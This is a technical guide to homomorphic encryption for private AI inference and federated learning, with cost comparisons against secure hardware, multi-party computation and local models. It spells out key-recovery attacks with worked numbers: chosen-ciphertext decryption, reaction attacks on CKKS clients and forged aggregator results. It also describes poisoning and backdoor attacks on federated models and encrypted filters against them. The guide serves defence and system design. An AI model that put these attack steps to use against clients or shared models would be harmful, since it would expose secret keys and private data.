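### The definition for each kind of deployment

The table assumes that the software generates its keys and noise correctly. "Outsiders" are people or computers without the secret key.

| Deployment | What outsiders see | Definition it needs |
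|---|---|---|
| One client queries a model and keeps the answers | Ciphertexts only | IND-CPA |
| The same, but the client resends inputs when answers look wrong | One bit per failure | IND-CPA-D |
| The client passes on scores computed under CKKS | Results with their errors | IND-CPA-D, through noise flooding |
| The client passes on labels or exact counts | Results that are almost always exact | IND-CPA-D, through a negligible failure rate |
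| Federated learning with one shared key; the model stays with the clients | Ciphertexts only | IND-CPA, until the clients publish the model |
| The same, but the aggregator or the public gets the model | Every published average | IND-CPA-D; Paillier already meets it |
| A data service with a fixed list of queries | Results of known programs | Application-aware IND-CPA-D, if the service enforces the list |
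| A data service that runs any query its users write | Results of programs an attacker may choose | Full IND-CPA-D |
| Threshold decryption | Results and decryption shares | The threshold version of IND-CPA-D, through smudging |
| A server that forges ciphertexts and watches how the client reacts | Reactions to inputs of its own making | More than IND-CPA-D |

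## Protect against servers and clients that break the protocol

An attacker in the IND-CPA-D game sees the decrypted results of honest calculations. A malicious server can also send the client a ciphertext that no honest calculation would produce, then watch what the client does after decrypting it. HE schemes can't prevent this by themselves, so the protection has to come from how the client handles answers.

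### Why free decryption breaks every homomorphic scheme

IND-CCA2 is the security definition that ordinary public-key encryption usually has to meet. It extends the IND-CPA game by letting the attacker have any ciphertext other than the challenge decrypted, both before and after receiving the challenge.

Homomorphic schemes can't provide adaptive chosen-ciphertext security at any key length, because anyone can turn the challenge into a different ciphertext of the same message. In the Paillier example, 683 encrypts 3 and 607 encrypts 0. If 683 is the challenge, the attacker can compute 683 · 607 mod 1225 = 531. The rules allow the attacker to submit 531 for decryption because it differs from the challenge, and it decrypts to 3.

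In the lattice schemes, the attacker can recover the secret key as well as the message. The shortest version of the attack is in a reply to Svetlana's thread *CCA attack resistance of the CKKS scheme*, on the OpenFHE library's forum. Decrypting a ciphertext (c₀, c₁) returns c₀ + c₁·s, so the ciphertext (0, 1) decrypts to s, the secret key. (OpenFHE writes the two halves in the opposite order from the toy scheme, where the same ciphertext has a = 1 and b = 0 and decrypts to 0 + 1 · 6 = 6.) Schemes whose evaluation keys encrypt functions of the secret key also fail the weaker definition IND-CCA1, in which the attacker can request decryptions only before receiving the challenge, because the attacker can submit a slightly altered evaluation key for decryption.

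No client would knowingly decrypt (0, 1) for its server, but a federated aggregator can mount a similar attack. In the Paillier round with three hospitals, the aggregator should multiply the three ciphertexts, but it could instead return hospital A's ciphertext raised to the third power. The hospitals would then decrypt 450,240 and compute averages of 0.50 and −0.20, which is exactly A's update. B and C would learn that update, and so would the aggregator if the group publishes the model. Only A might notice anything wrong.

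Threshold decryption doesn't on its own stop an aggregator from substituting another ciphertext for the sum, because the clients jointly decrypt whatever the aggregator sends. Linked keys protect better against this, since a client's decryption share doesn't depend on anything the aggregator returns. With threshold keys, a client can also check the aggregator by downloading every client's signed ciphertext, adding them up and comparing the sum byte for byte. This check would be unsafe with one shared key, because the checking client could decrypt everyone's updates.

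### Learning the key from accepted and rejected answers

A client that never shares a decrypted result may still reveal whether it accepted the result. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) showed that this single bit per answer is enough to find a CKKS key.

The toy scheme with modulus 1000 and scale 10 shows how. Each coefficient of a typical CKKS key is −1, 0 or 1, so let the key s be one of these. The public key is an encryption of zero, (a, −a·s + e). The server adds the scale, 10, to the first half. The result decrypts to 10·s + e, which is the key itself plus a little noise. The server then multiplies by 4, which pushes any nonzero value out of the range from −1 to 1 that the client accepts. If the client rejects the answer, a second query with 4 subtracted gives the sign. With a = 123 and e = 1:

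| Key s | Public key | After adding 10 | Decrypts to | First query (times 4) | Second query (minus 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (123, 878) | (133, 878) | 1.1 | 4.4, rejected | 0.4, accepted |
| 0 | (123, 1) | (133, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4, accepted | Not needed |
| −1 | (123, 124) | (133, 124) | −0.9 | −3.6, rejected | −7.6, rejected |

A real key is a polynomial with thousands of coefficients. The server moves them into slots with the coefficient-to-slot transform, a standard step of bootstrapping, and multiplies all slots but one by zero. It also adds a fresh encryption of zero, so every query looks like a new ciphertext. Earlier reaction attacks on BFV, BGV and TFHE resent one ciphertext with small changes, which a client could spot in its logs.

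The attack uses one query per coefficient to test whether it is zero, N in total, and a second query for each of the roughly two-thirds that are nonzero. Bian and colleagues recovered the whole key in every run, using an average of about 6,830 queries at N = 4096 and 109,000 at N = 65,536. These counts are close to the minimum for an attack that relies only on one-bit replies. A coefficient with three equally likely values contains log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so such an attack needs about 6,490 queries at N = 4096.

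Recovering a sparse key, which is nearly all zeros, takes far fewer queries. The server tests many slots at once and, whenever the client rejects, splits the group in half and tests again. This took 338 queries for a key with 32 nonzero coefficients at N = 4096, and 1,801 for one with 128 at N = 65,536. The server can then work out the signs from the public key without further queries, in 0.4 seconds for 32 nonzero coefficients and 25 minutes for 128.

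These experiments used a simulated client that replied immediately. A hospital that sends 500 notes a day would need seven months to answer 109,000 queries, but less than four days to answer 1,801. Many bootstrapping implementations use sparse keys and supply the rotation keys that the attack requires, so the fast case isn't rare.

The attack is easy to notice if the server does nothing to hide it, because the client rejects about 60% of the answers under an ordinary key. But the server can add each query to an honest result, so that the answers the client accepts are also correct, and it can spread the queries among thousands of unaltered results.

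### Which deployments are exposed

Bian and colleagues list three conditions, and the attack works only if all of them hold:

- The client decrypts whatever the server sends.
- It checks whether the result is in a plausible range.
- The server can observe the outcome, for instance through a retry, an error message or the next step of the protocol.

The server also needs the public key and the rotation keys for the coefficient-to-slot transform. An encrypted language model that bootstraps under CKKS normally has them. A shallow model such as the fraud detector may not, but having only a few keys doesn't make it safe, since two or three suitable ones can generate the rest, as Bian and colleagues point out. An aggregator that only adds ciphertexts has no use for rotation keys, so this attack doesn't apply there. The triage service is safe if the labels stay inside the hospital and the hospital's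 software never resends a note because the label looked odd.

Noise flooding doesn't help. The forged value is about 4 and the client accepts at most 1, so the added noise would have to be around 3, which would also ruin honest answers.

The best defence is for the client to behave identically after good and bad answers, so that its reaction gives the server no signal. The client logs the failures locally, and staff sort the affected notes by hand. If it can't hide its reaction completely, it can count rejections per key and retire the key at a limit. Bian and colleagues don't give a number for the limit, but for sparse keys it should be far below 338. Each new key requires another upload of evaluation keys, which would be 45 GB for a system like Bel-0.

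### Proving that the server ran the promised model

Even a client that never reacts to the answers it receives has no evidence that they are right. The triage provider could run a smaller model to save GPU time, or ignore the notes, encrypt "not urgent" with the hospital's public key and send that back. Belfort acknowledges this limit for Bel-0 and correctly notes that conventional cloud AI services don't prove their answers are right either. But a provider has more reason to cheat when it computes on encrypted data, because the honest calculation takes so much more hardware.

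Verifiable homomorphic encryption lets the client check that the server ran the agreed program. In the most general method, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, the server sends a cryptographic proof that it produced the returned ciphertext by running the program with those weights on the client's ciphertext. The client checks the proof before decrypting, so it rejects a forged ciphertext such as (0, 1). If the check uses only public information, the client can let the server see that it rejected an answer without revealing anything about its secret key.

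One difficulty is the amount of arithmetic to prove. At N = 16,384 with six primes, a polynomial has about 98,000 numbers, and every rotation or multiplication transforms them several times. The rounding in rescaling and key switching is also hard to express in the equations that proof systems use. Bian and colleagues say that recent verifiable schemes for CKKS would reject their forged ciphertexts, but that the "substantial efficiency penalty", for which they give no figure, makes these schemes hard to use in practice.

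Proofs about training can take many hours to generate, even when the training is unencrypted. *Robust Federated Learning via Byzantine Filtering over Encrypted Updates* (Bendoukha, Boudguiga and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that takes ten minutes to prove each pass through the data for an image classifier, and another that takes up to 100 hours for a complete training run with differential privacy.

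A lighter method hides test values among the real ones. In the CryptoNets layout, each of 4096 slots holds a different image. The client can fill 40 secretly chosen slots with images whose correct classes it knows, using 1% of the capacity. The server applies the same operations to every slot, so a different model would also change the test answers. This doesn't work when one prompt fills the whole ciphertext. The client also sees the test values only after decrypting, so if it complains about a wrong one, the server can exploit that reaction.

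### Test queries with known answers

Until proofs become practical, an operator can test the server by sending whole requests whose answers it already knows. These tests work better than they would on an ordinary service because encryption keeps the server from telling a test note from a real one, as long as their size and timing match.

If the weights are public, the hospital gets the reference answers from its own unencrypted copy of the model. If they are secret, it can give the provider 200 invented notes when they sign the contract and record the model's labels and scores. The provider will have read these notes, but it can't recognise them later when they are encrypted. Comparing the later results with the recorded ones shows whether the model has changed since the contract, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

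The number of tests needed depends on how often a substitute model would answer differently. If a cheaper model gives a different label on 10% of the test notes, 29 tests will detect it with 95% probability, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. If the provider uses the cheaper model for only one request in a hundred, the client needs about 3,000 tests. Notes near the boundary between urgent and not urgent make better tests, because a different model is more likely to label them differently. CKKS results vary slightly, so the client should allow a small tolerance when comparing scores.

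The hospital should collect the results and review them once a month, instead of reacting to each one. That way the server learns at most one bit per month.

With a public model, the client can also send the same ciphertext to two providers that don't collude. Homomorphic operations are deterministic unless the program adds fresh randomness, so two honest servers running the same software with the same settings should return identical ciphertexts. The client can compare them without decrypting, but it pays for the calculation twice.

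### Poisoned updates that the aggregator can't see

Clients can also break the protocol. In the Paillier round, each hospital was supposed to encrypt numbers from 0 to 200. If hospital C encrypts 650 instead of 68 for the first weight, the ciphertext looks normal to the aggregator, but the sum is 912 and the average comes out as 2.04 instead of 0.10, far outside the range from −1 to 1.

In a poisoning attack, a client sends updates meant to corrupt the model. Researchers call a client that may send anything Byzantine. Some attackers try to stop the model from learning, for example by training on wrong labels or sending the reverse of their real update. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input.

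A client could attach a zero-knowledge proof that its encrypted values are within the agreed range, which reveals nothing else about them. This would stop the 650, but not a backdoor that stays within the range. A proof of correct training wouldn't stop that backdoor either, because a client can train correctly on poisoned data.

Without encryption, an aggregator can compare the updates and discard the odd ones. One common rule, Krum, scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest score. With n clients, of which up to f may be malicious, it counts the n − f − 2 nearest. Take five updates of one number each, 10, 11, 12, 15 and 50, with f = 1. Each score adds up two distances:

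- 10 scores 1 + 4 = 5
- 11 scores 1 + 1 = 2
- 12 scores 1 + 4 = 5
- 15 scores 9 + 16 = 25
- 50 scores 1,225 + 1,444 = 2,669

Krum picks 11, while a plain average would give 19.6. Krum also discards the other honest clients' updates, so a variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the best-scoring updates.

Rules like this can penalize honest clients whose data are unusual. For example, they may mistake a children's hospital for an attacker when the other clients are general hospitals. *BPFLH* (2026) presents a CKKS method designed to make this mistake less often, and reports better accuracy than existing robust methods when clients' data differ.

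### Comparing encrypted updates

Under CKKS, the distances are easy to compute because they need only subtraction and squaring. Sorting them is the hard part. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Lancelot*, leave the sorting to a separate key centre that holds the secret key:

1. The clients encrypt their models and send them to the server.
2. The server computes the encrypted distance between every pair of models and sends the distances to the key centre.
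3. The key centre decrypts and sorts them. It returns an encrypted list with a 1 for each client to keep and a 0 for the others.
4. The server multiplies the models by this list and adds them up, without learning which ones it kept.
5. The key centre decrypts the total and sends it to the clients.

Jiang and colleagues tested targeted and untargeted poisoning. In their tests on medical images, a tenth of the clients trained on wrong labels, and the encrypted rules reached about the same accuracy as their unencrypted versions. The times per training round for ResNet-34, an image classifier with 21 million weights, were:

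| Rule | Clients | Unencrypted | OpenFHE | Lancelot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10 | 30 s | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Multi-Krum | 50 | 41 s | 93 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Median | 100 | 81 s | 265 hours | 12.4 hours |

Ten clients form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the method suits small groups. Nearly all of the speedup over OpenFHE comes from GPU acceleration, which alone brought the Krum round down to 560 seconds. The cryptographic improvements reduced it further to 548.

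Lancelot's privacy also depends heavily on the key centre, which sees how far apart the clients' models are and could decrypt every model if the server passed on the ciphertexts. A hospital group would have to find an institution it trusts with this access, although HE was supposed to avoid much of the need for such trust.

*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the key among several servers, so updates stay private as long as one server is honest. The servers multiply everything by a secret random number r before they decrypt the distances. With r = 7, the five Krum scores all become 49 times larger, but their order stays the same, so the servers can sort them in plaintext. A malicious client knows its own update and the server sees r times that update, so the client could help the server find r. To prevent this, the protocol also adds a random amount small enough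 to leave the order unchanged. Kasyap and colleagues report that *PRoVeFL* runs up to ten times as fast as ELSA, an earlier two-server system.

PRoVeFL also lets the servers check each other's arithmetic. For every value u in its update, a client publishes g^u, where g is a public number. The servers can then confirm that 3 and 4 sum to 7 by checking that g³ · g⁴ = g⁷. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its part of the decryption.

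The commitments look unsafe as specified. g^u contains no random factor, so anyone can compute it for every likely u and look for a match, as with Paillier encryption without the randomiser. If u is a 16-bit value, there are only 65,536 possibilities to try. Before using the system, a designer would have to add a random factor to each commitment and adapt the checks.

### Filtering updates with an encrypted classifier

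Bendoukha and colleagues use a small classifier to recognise malicious updates, without comparing clients with each other. The server trains the classifier in advance on public data. To do this, the server simulates many training runs and, at each step, produces one honest and one malicious update as labelled examples. For each attack, it picks the model layer in which the honest and malicious updates differ most and reduces that layer to 8 or 64 numbers.

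During the real training, the clients hold shares of a CKKS key. The server runs the classifier on each encrypted update, and a steep sigmoid turns the result into an encrypted weight near 1 for honest updates and near 0 for malicious ones. The server multiplies each client's model by its weight, adds the models up and divides by the total weight. Nobody learns which clients the server filtered out, which protects honest clients but also prevents the group from expelling the attackers.

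In the tests, five of ten clients were malicious. The F1 score combines how many attackers the filter catches with how often its accusations are right, and 100% is perfect. The times are for a laptop processor:

| Attack | Model and data | F1 score | Time for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | VGG11, traffic signs | 90.3% | 6.8 s |
| Reversed updates | ResNet-14, small photos | 94.1% | 6.4 s |
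| Flipped labels | Three-layer network, income data | 91.5% | 24.4 s |
| Shuffled labels | LeNet-5, handwriting | 89.2% | 7.1 s |

The backdoor was a square of four pixels that made the model read any sign as "End of speed limit". It worked almost every time without the filter and less than 25% of the time with it. With the filter, accuracy on normal signs was about 5% below that of a group without attackers. For shuffled labels, the gap was about 10%.

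The published total for a round with the backdoor filter is 8.3 seconds. That total seems to count the filter only once, so a server that filters ten updates one after another would need more than a minute. Bootstrapping adds 23 to 33 seconds, but the server can do it while the clients train.

The final division has a flaw that these tests were unlikely to reveal. The server approximates 1/S, where S is the total weight, by starting from 4 − 4S and refining it twice. The relative error is then (1 − 2S)⁸. With half the clients malicious, S is about 0.5 and the error almost vanishes. At S = 0.9, every weight in the new model is 17% too small. If all the clients are honest and the filter trusts them fully, S is 1, the estimate is 0, and the new model is all zeros. A different starting value would fix this, but a group should test the system with no attackers before relying on it.

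The filter also learns to detect only the kinds of attack in its training examples. For two of the four tasks, those examples came from the same dataset as the clients' data, but from different records. Bendoukha and colleagues leave more complex attacks to future work. An attacker who knows the method could design an update that passes the filter.

A hospital can also test each newly decrypted model on held-out records and go back to the previous model if accuracy drops. This catches reversed updates and shuffled labels, but not a backdoor, which barely changes accuracy on ordinary records. The hospital should keep sending updates on schedule whether or not it rejects a model, so that a malicious aggregator can't tell from its behaviour which models it rejected.

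## Estimate the cost and compare the alternatives

Answering an encrypted prompt takes thousands of times more computation than answering an unencrypted one, and the customer pays for it. A designer can estimate most of this cost before writing any code, then compare it with the cost of three other ways to hide a prompt: secure hardware, multi-party computation, and running the model on the client's own machines.

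### Where the overhead comes from

Encryption makes the data much bigger. With the settings used in *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a compiler and runtime for encrypted models on GPUs, a fresh ciphertext has two polynomials of 65,536 coefficients with 1,446 bits each, or 24 MB. It holds up to 32,768 values, so each value takes about 720 bytes, compared with two bytes unencrypted.

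The weights also grow, even though they stay unencrypted, because the server has to encode them as polynomials. For Llama 3 8B, the encoded weights would take up 112 TB, or 14 kB per weight. Cerium arranges the weights so that each encoded vector repeats the same short pattern, and stores the pattern once. This reduces the total to 982 GB, which is still about 60 times the size of the original model.

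Each rotation also reads an evaluation key. If the key comes in four pieces at Cerium's full modulus of 1,782 bits, the GPU reads about 117 MB of key to rotate 24 MB of data. In tests by Garimella and colleagues, multiplying the same two encrypted matrices took 67 to 172 seconds on a CPU, depending on how many levels the ciphertexts had left.

Bootstraps add to the running time. Garimella and colleagues removed the activation function from the feed-forward part of GPT-2, which also eliminated a bootstrap and a polynomial of degree 127. This cut the time for that part of a layer from 62 seconds to 15 but raised perplexity from 2.7 to 3.4.

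Moving data is the slowest part of nearly all these steps. Garimella and colleagues counted the instructions and memory traffic of each basic CKKS operation and found roughly 0.1 integer operations per byte moved. Addition shows why the ratio is so low. To add two coefficients, the processor reads two 8-byte numbers, adds them, subtracts the modulus if necessary, and writes 8 bytes back, which is two or three operations for 24 bytes. At 0.1 operations per byte, memory that delivers 100 GB per second supports only 10 billion operations per second, while 48 cores at 2.4 GHz could do 115 billion, so adding cores would not make it faster.

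Much of the advantage of GPUs over CPUs comes from their higher memory bandwidth. *FIDESlib* (2025), which presents a GPU library for CKKS, gives about 100 GB per second for current CPU memory and over 1 TB per second for an RTX 4090. But *Theodosian* (2025) found that memory bandwidth still limits bootstrapping on an RTX 5090, and that the fast cache on GPUs delivers data only two to four times as quickly as their main memory.

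### Estimating a workload before building it

Cerium's published measurements are detailed enough to serve as a rough calculator for transformer models with 128 encrypted tokens:

1. Count the bootstraps. BERT-Base needed 997 for its 12 layers and Llama 3 8B needed 5,890 for 32, or about 83 and 184 per layer.
2. Multiply by the time of one bootstrap, which is 34 milliseconds on an A100, 19.5 on an H100 and 14.5 on a B200.
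3. Multiply by two or three to cover everything else. On one B200, bootstraps account for about 51% of BERT-Base's 28.3 seconds and 35% of Llama's 241 seconds.
4. Add up the memory: 10 to 50 GB of evaluation keys, and 120 to 150 bytes for each weight after compression. If the total exceeds what the GPU holds (about 180 GB on a B200), the weights have to travel from the host's memory for every request.
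5. Multiply the GPU-seconds by the price of a GPU.

Suppose the hospital wants a triage classifier with six layers the size of BERT-Base's. Each note needs about 500 bootstraps, which take 7.2 seconds on a B200, so processing a note takes 14 to 22 seconds in total. The encoded weights, half as many as BERT-Base's, take up about 8 GB and fit easily in the GPU's memory. At $4 per GPU-hour, each note costs around two cents, and 500 notes a day cost $8 to $12.

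Splitting one encrypted inference across more GPUs shortens the wait but raises the price. BERT-Base takes 28.3 seconds on one B200 and 8.8 seconds on eight, which is an increase from 28 to 70 GPU-seconds in total. A hospital that sorts notes overnight doesn't need each result quickly, so it should process a separate note on each GPU.

The estimate also assumes software that manages memory well, and this assumption matters more than any other. Jayashankar and colleagues' Llama run took 275 seconds when they loaded each layer's weights in advance and 3,334 seconds when the GPU fetched them on demand. Timing one layer with its weights already loaded and multiplying by 32 leaves out this delay.

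### The gap of four orders of magnitude

Al Badawi and colleagues put the gap between encrypted and plain inference at roughly four orders of magnitude, and call it the main barrier to practical use. Jayashankar and colleagues measured both sides on the same GPU, a single B200:

| Model | Encrypted | Plain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, one small image | 0.456 s | 0.002 s | 228 |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 28.3 s | 0.005 s | 5,660 |
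| Llama 3 8B, 128-token prompt | 241 s | 0.02 s | 12,050 |

The ratio depends on how fully the plain model uses the GPU. ResNet-20 is so small that the GPU probably spends most of the two milliseconds starting the calculation, which means the ratio understates how much encryption slows the model down.

Bel-0 shows the same effect more strongly. It produces 1.7 tokens per second on eight B200s. On the same eight GPUs, the cloud company Lambda reached 160,403 tokens per second with plain Llama 3.1 8B in MLPerf, the industry's standard speed test. That is 94,000 times as many. (Lambda's weights had only 4 bits each, which helps the plain model somewhat.)

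Memory bandwidth limits the speed of unencrypted inference for a single user, because the GPU has to read all eight billion weights for every token. A B200 reads about 8 TB per second, which allows up to 500 tokens per second with 16-bit weights and 2,000 with 4-bit weights. NVIDIA reports 1,000 tokens per second per user on B200s for gpt-oss, a different open model. If we take 1,000 as a middle value, a Bel-0 user waits about 600 times as long per token as a user of unencrypted inference.

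The two ratios differ by a factor of 160. The plain model needs one GPU for that single user, while Bel-0 occupies eight, which accounts for a factor of 8. The other factor of 20 comes from batching. A GPU that serves one user spends its time reading weights and does little arithmetic with each. If it has hundreds of prompts, it reads each weight once and uses it for all of them, so Lambda got 20,000 tokens per second from each GPU instead of 1,000.

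Encrypted inference gains less from batching than plaintext inference does. The server can't pack two customers' tokens into one ciphertext, because each customer's data is encrypted under a different key. In Bel-0, each customer's evaluation keys also take 45 GB, so a B200 has room for three customers' keys plus some working space. One copy of the encoded weights can serve all customers, though, and each customer can pack many of its own requests into one ciphertext.

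The ratio of 600 matters to a user who wants to know how long an answer takes, and the ratio of 94,000 matters to a provider that has to set a price.

### What a token costs

The number of tokens per dollar is 3,600 times the tokens per second, divided by the number of GPUs and the hourly price of each. At an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU-hour:

| System | Tokens per hour | Cost per hour | Tokens per dollar |
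|---|---|---|---|
| Bel-0, one user, eight B200s | 6,120 | $32 | 191 |
| Belfort's estimate, several users, one B200 | 11,200 | $4 | 2,800 |
| Plain Llama 3.1 8B, eight busy B200s | 577 million | $32 | 18 million |

Rental prices vary a lot, but the cost of owning the hardware sets a floor. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* puts that cost at $1.73 per hour for a B200 at the largest cloud companies, based on a July 2026 survey. Even at that price, a dollar buys only 442 tokens from Bel-0.

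Bel-0 takes up to five seconds to produce a one-word label, which costs 4.4 cents. A 100-token answer takes about 63 seconds and costs 56 cents.

Belfort's 2,800 tokens per dollar is an estimate based on its benchmarks, for a service it plans to release in 2027. It requires 3.1 tokens per second from a single GPU at $4 per hour, or 1.3 at $1.73 per hour. The higher rate is 15 times what Bel-0 now gets from each of its eight GPUs. Running on one GPU avoids the traffic between GPUs, but this saved only about 30% of the GPU time for Llama in Cerium. Most of the gain would have to come from using each GPU more fully. If Belfort plans to do this by packing several tokens into one ciphertext, the requests have to share a key, which suits a batch of notes from one hospital better than prompts from strangers. Even at 2,800 tokens per dollar, the encrypted model would cost 6,400 times as much as the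 unencrypted one.

### GPU libraries and dedicated chips

Software has improved quickly. Cerium's first version took 134 seconds to process a 128-token Llama prompt on eight B200s, and the current version takes 43. One reason is that it merges the many tiny programs a GPU runs during a bootstrap, so it runs 472 of them, compared with 1,490 in Cheddar, an earlier hand-written library. On one B200, a bootstrap now takes 14.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for Cheddar. On eight, it takes 7.5.

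Newer consumer cards also do well. Shokri and Tsoutsos reported 7 seconds per input for BERT-Base on an RTX 5090, compared with 30 seconds on an A100.

Dedicated chips are harder to judge. Jayashankar and colleagues compared Cerium on eight B200 GPUs with three published chip designs. Cerium matched CraterLake, and was 2.3 times slower than ARK and 4.4 times slower than Cinnamon with eight chips. The GPU figures are measured, but the chip figures are simulated, and a real chip may run slower than its simulation. The designs also have no price to compare because nobody mass-produces them. All three schedule every step in advance, and according to Jayashankar and colleagues they can't run a model like Llama 3 8B that doesn't fit in the accelerator's memory.

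Vendors promise much higher speeds. Cornami, a chip company whose chief scientist for algorithms is Craig Gentry, advertises encrypted AI at "near plaintext speeds". It bases this claim on a faster way of multiplying encrypted data by readable weights, which it says makes up more than 90% of a language model's computation. If the share is 90%, the remaining 10% would limit the speedup to a factor of ten even if the new method took no time at all. A share of 99% would limit it to a factor of a hundred. Closing a gap of 10,000 requires speeding up everything else as well, including softmax and the bootstraps. A buyer should ask Cornami for the time to the first token, the time per further token and the hardware used before relying on the claim.

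De Poorter writes that Belfort will build its own hardware after its next model. The company hopes that by 2029 customers will pay less for encrypted AI than for running a model on their own machines. The announcement gives no measurements of this hardware.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware takes a different approach. The data get decrypted, but only inside a processor that shuts out the machine's owner. It works in three steps:

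1. The processor measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. This is called attestation.
2. The client checks the signature and the measurement, then agrees on an encryption key with the protected software.
3. The client sends its prompt under that key. The protected software decrypts it and runs the model at nearly full speed. The hardware encrypts the data again whenever they leave the processor for main memory or travel to a GPU.

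Confidential computing has far less overhead than FHE. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same models on the same eight B200s with protection on and off. Inference lost 1% to 3% of its throughput with well-configured software, and training lost 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the result, but other measurements are similar. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4% to 8% on H100s and under 10% on CPUs. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that protection added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-weight model with long inputs.

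Bad configuration can raise the performance loss from confidential computing to 30% or 40%. Each command from the CPU to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer under this protection. In Asad and Grunseid's test, each step of text generation sent 181 commands and took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. When they bundled the commands into one, a step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it. A buyer whose provider quotes a large surcharge for confidential computing should ask whether the provider's software bundles GPU commands.

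Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and the AI features in Meta's WhatsApp already process requests this way.

The weak point of trusted hardware is physical access. In October 2025, university researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that records the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory, using a plug-in device built for under $1,000. On the Intel and AMD processors they tested, the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext. Paillier encryption avoids this weakness by using a randomiser. By matching ciphertexts, the researchers recovered secret keys, including keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs. Battering RAM, published the same month, uses a $50 device on an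 older type of memory to redirect the processor's reads and writes.

The cloud host's staff have the best physical access, and they may be the people the client is trying to exclude. Secure hardware is much stronger against a remote intruder. It would have hidden prompts from a thief who broke into an inference provider's ordinary servers, but not from one who exploited a flaw in the protected software, as happened at NEAR AI.

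Asad and Grunseid didn't test whether the protection holds, so their figures say nothing about security.

Besides being faster than FHE, secure hardware lets the client verify through attestation which software produced the answer. A provider could combine the two by running the FHE calculation inside secure hardware, with little overhead. If someone then broke the hardware, the client would lose its evidence that the provider ran the right model, but its prompts would stay encrypted.

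### Multi-party computation

In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a random-looking piece of the data and work on the pieces together. To hide 3 and 4 from two servers, a client can split 3 into 417 and 586 (which add up to 3 mod 1000) and 4 into 250 and 754. The first server gets 417 and 250, and the second gets 586 and 754. Each server adds its two pieces mod 1000 without learning 3, 4 or their sum. The results, 667 and 340, add up to 7 mod 1000.

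Multiplying takes communication. The servers need pieces of three helper numbers that nobody knows in full, say a = 5, b = 2 and c = a·b = 10. They tell each other enough to compute 3 − a = −2 and 4 − b = 2, which reveal nothing because a and b are random and the servers use them only once. The product is then

c + (−2)·b + 2·a + (−2)·2 = 10 − 4 + 10 − 4 = 12

Each server can compute its own piece of this sum. They prepare the helper numbers in advance, often with additively homomorphic encryption.

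Multi-party computation has no noise or bootstrapping, its arithmetic is fast, and it can compare numbers exactly, which CKKS can't. But each comparison takes many rounds of messages, and a neural network contains millions of comparisons. Comparisons in the same layer can share rounds, but each layer has to finish before the next one starts. If a model needs 100 rounds for each of 12 layers and a round trip takes 40 milliseconds, the parties spend 48 seconds waiting for the network.

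Hybrid systems use HE for the matrix products and multi-party computation for the activations. In BOLT, a well-known example, the two parties are the client and the server. Jayashankar and colleagues report that BOLT takes 91 seconds to run BERT-Base on 128 tokens, even on a fast local network, while their FHE system, Cerium, takes 8.8 seconds. The comparison favours FHE because Cerium used eight data-centre GPUs and BOLT ran on CPUs. On one B200 GPU, Cerium took 28.3 seconds. Still, the results show that FHE is no longer necessarily slower than hybrids, and it lets the client go offline while the server works.

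The trust assumption depends on who the parties are. If the client is one of them, it needs to trust only its own machine. If two companies hold the pieces, the client has to trust the companies not to combine them, and it would never find out if they did. That trust isn't justified when the companies are subsidiaries of one group, or when the pieces sit on two servers in the same cloud.

### Running the model locally

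If the provider publishes its weights, the client can run the model on its own hardware and doesn't need encrypted inference. Llama 3.1 8B takes 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and fits on an RTX 4090. The card's memory bandwidth of over 1 TB per second allows about 60 tokens per second for one user, 35 times as fast as Bel-0 running the same model on eight much more expensive GPUs.

It is also cheap, even if the card sits idle for most of the day. If the card costs $2,000 and lasts three years, it costs $1.83 a day. At 50 tokens per second, two minutes of use a day produce 6,000 tokens, or about 3,300 per dollar, which is more than the 2,800 Belfort estimates for its future service. An hour of use a day produces about 100,000 tokens per dollar. Belfort's goal for 2029 is therefore very ambitious for models of this size.

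The client has to run and secure a computer. An intruder on the hospital's network could read the prompts, but the notes are already on that network.

A client can't run a model locally if the provider keeps the weights secret or the model is too large for the client's hardware. Encrypted inference can help with the first problem today but not yet with the second, because models too large for a hospital's own hardware are also too large to run under encryption at a reasonable price.

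| Approach | Whom the client has to trust | Speed | Known breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHE | Its own device and software | Hundreds of times slower for small models, around 10,000 for language models | Key recovery if the server sees decrypted results or the client's reactions |
| Secure hardware | The chip makers, the protected software and anyone who can touch the machine | 1% to 10% slower | TEE.fail, Battering RAM, flaws in the protected software |
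| Multi-party computation | That the parties don't collude | Depends on the network; BERT-Base took 91 seconds | Collusion, which leaves no trace |
| Local model | Its own staff and network | Full speed of its own hardware | Ordinary break-ins |

Andreoletti and colleagues recommend a similar order for language models: secure hardware for large-scale use today, then designs that add cryptography to rely less on the hardware, with FHE as the long-term goal.

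### Choosing by task

FHE suits a small classifier if the provider's weights are secret, the client keeps the result and few users are active at once. The price hardly matters, because two seconds on one processor thread, as in Google's fraud detector, cost a tiny fraction of a cent.

**Private lookup** is the best case for HE because the calculation is shallow, needs no bootstrapping and returns a short answer. Apple already runs it for consumers. HE is only needed here if the list is too large or too secret to put on the client's device, since otherwise the device can search it locally.

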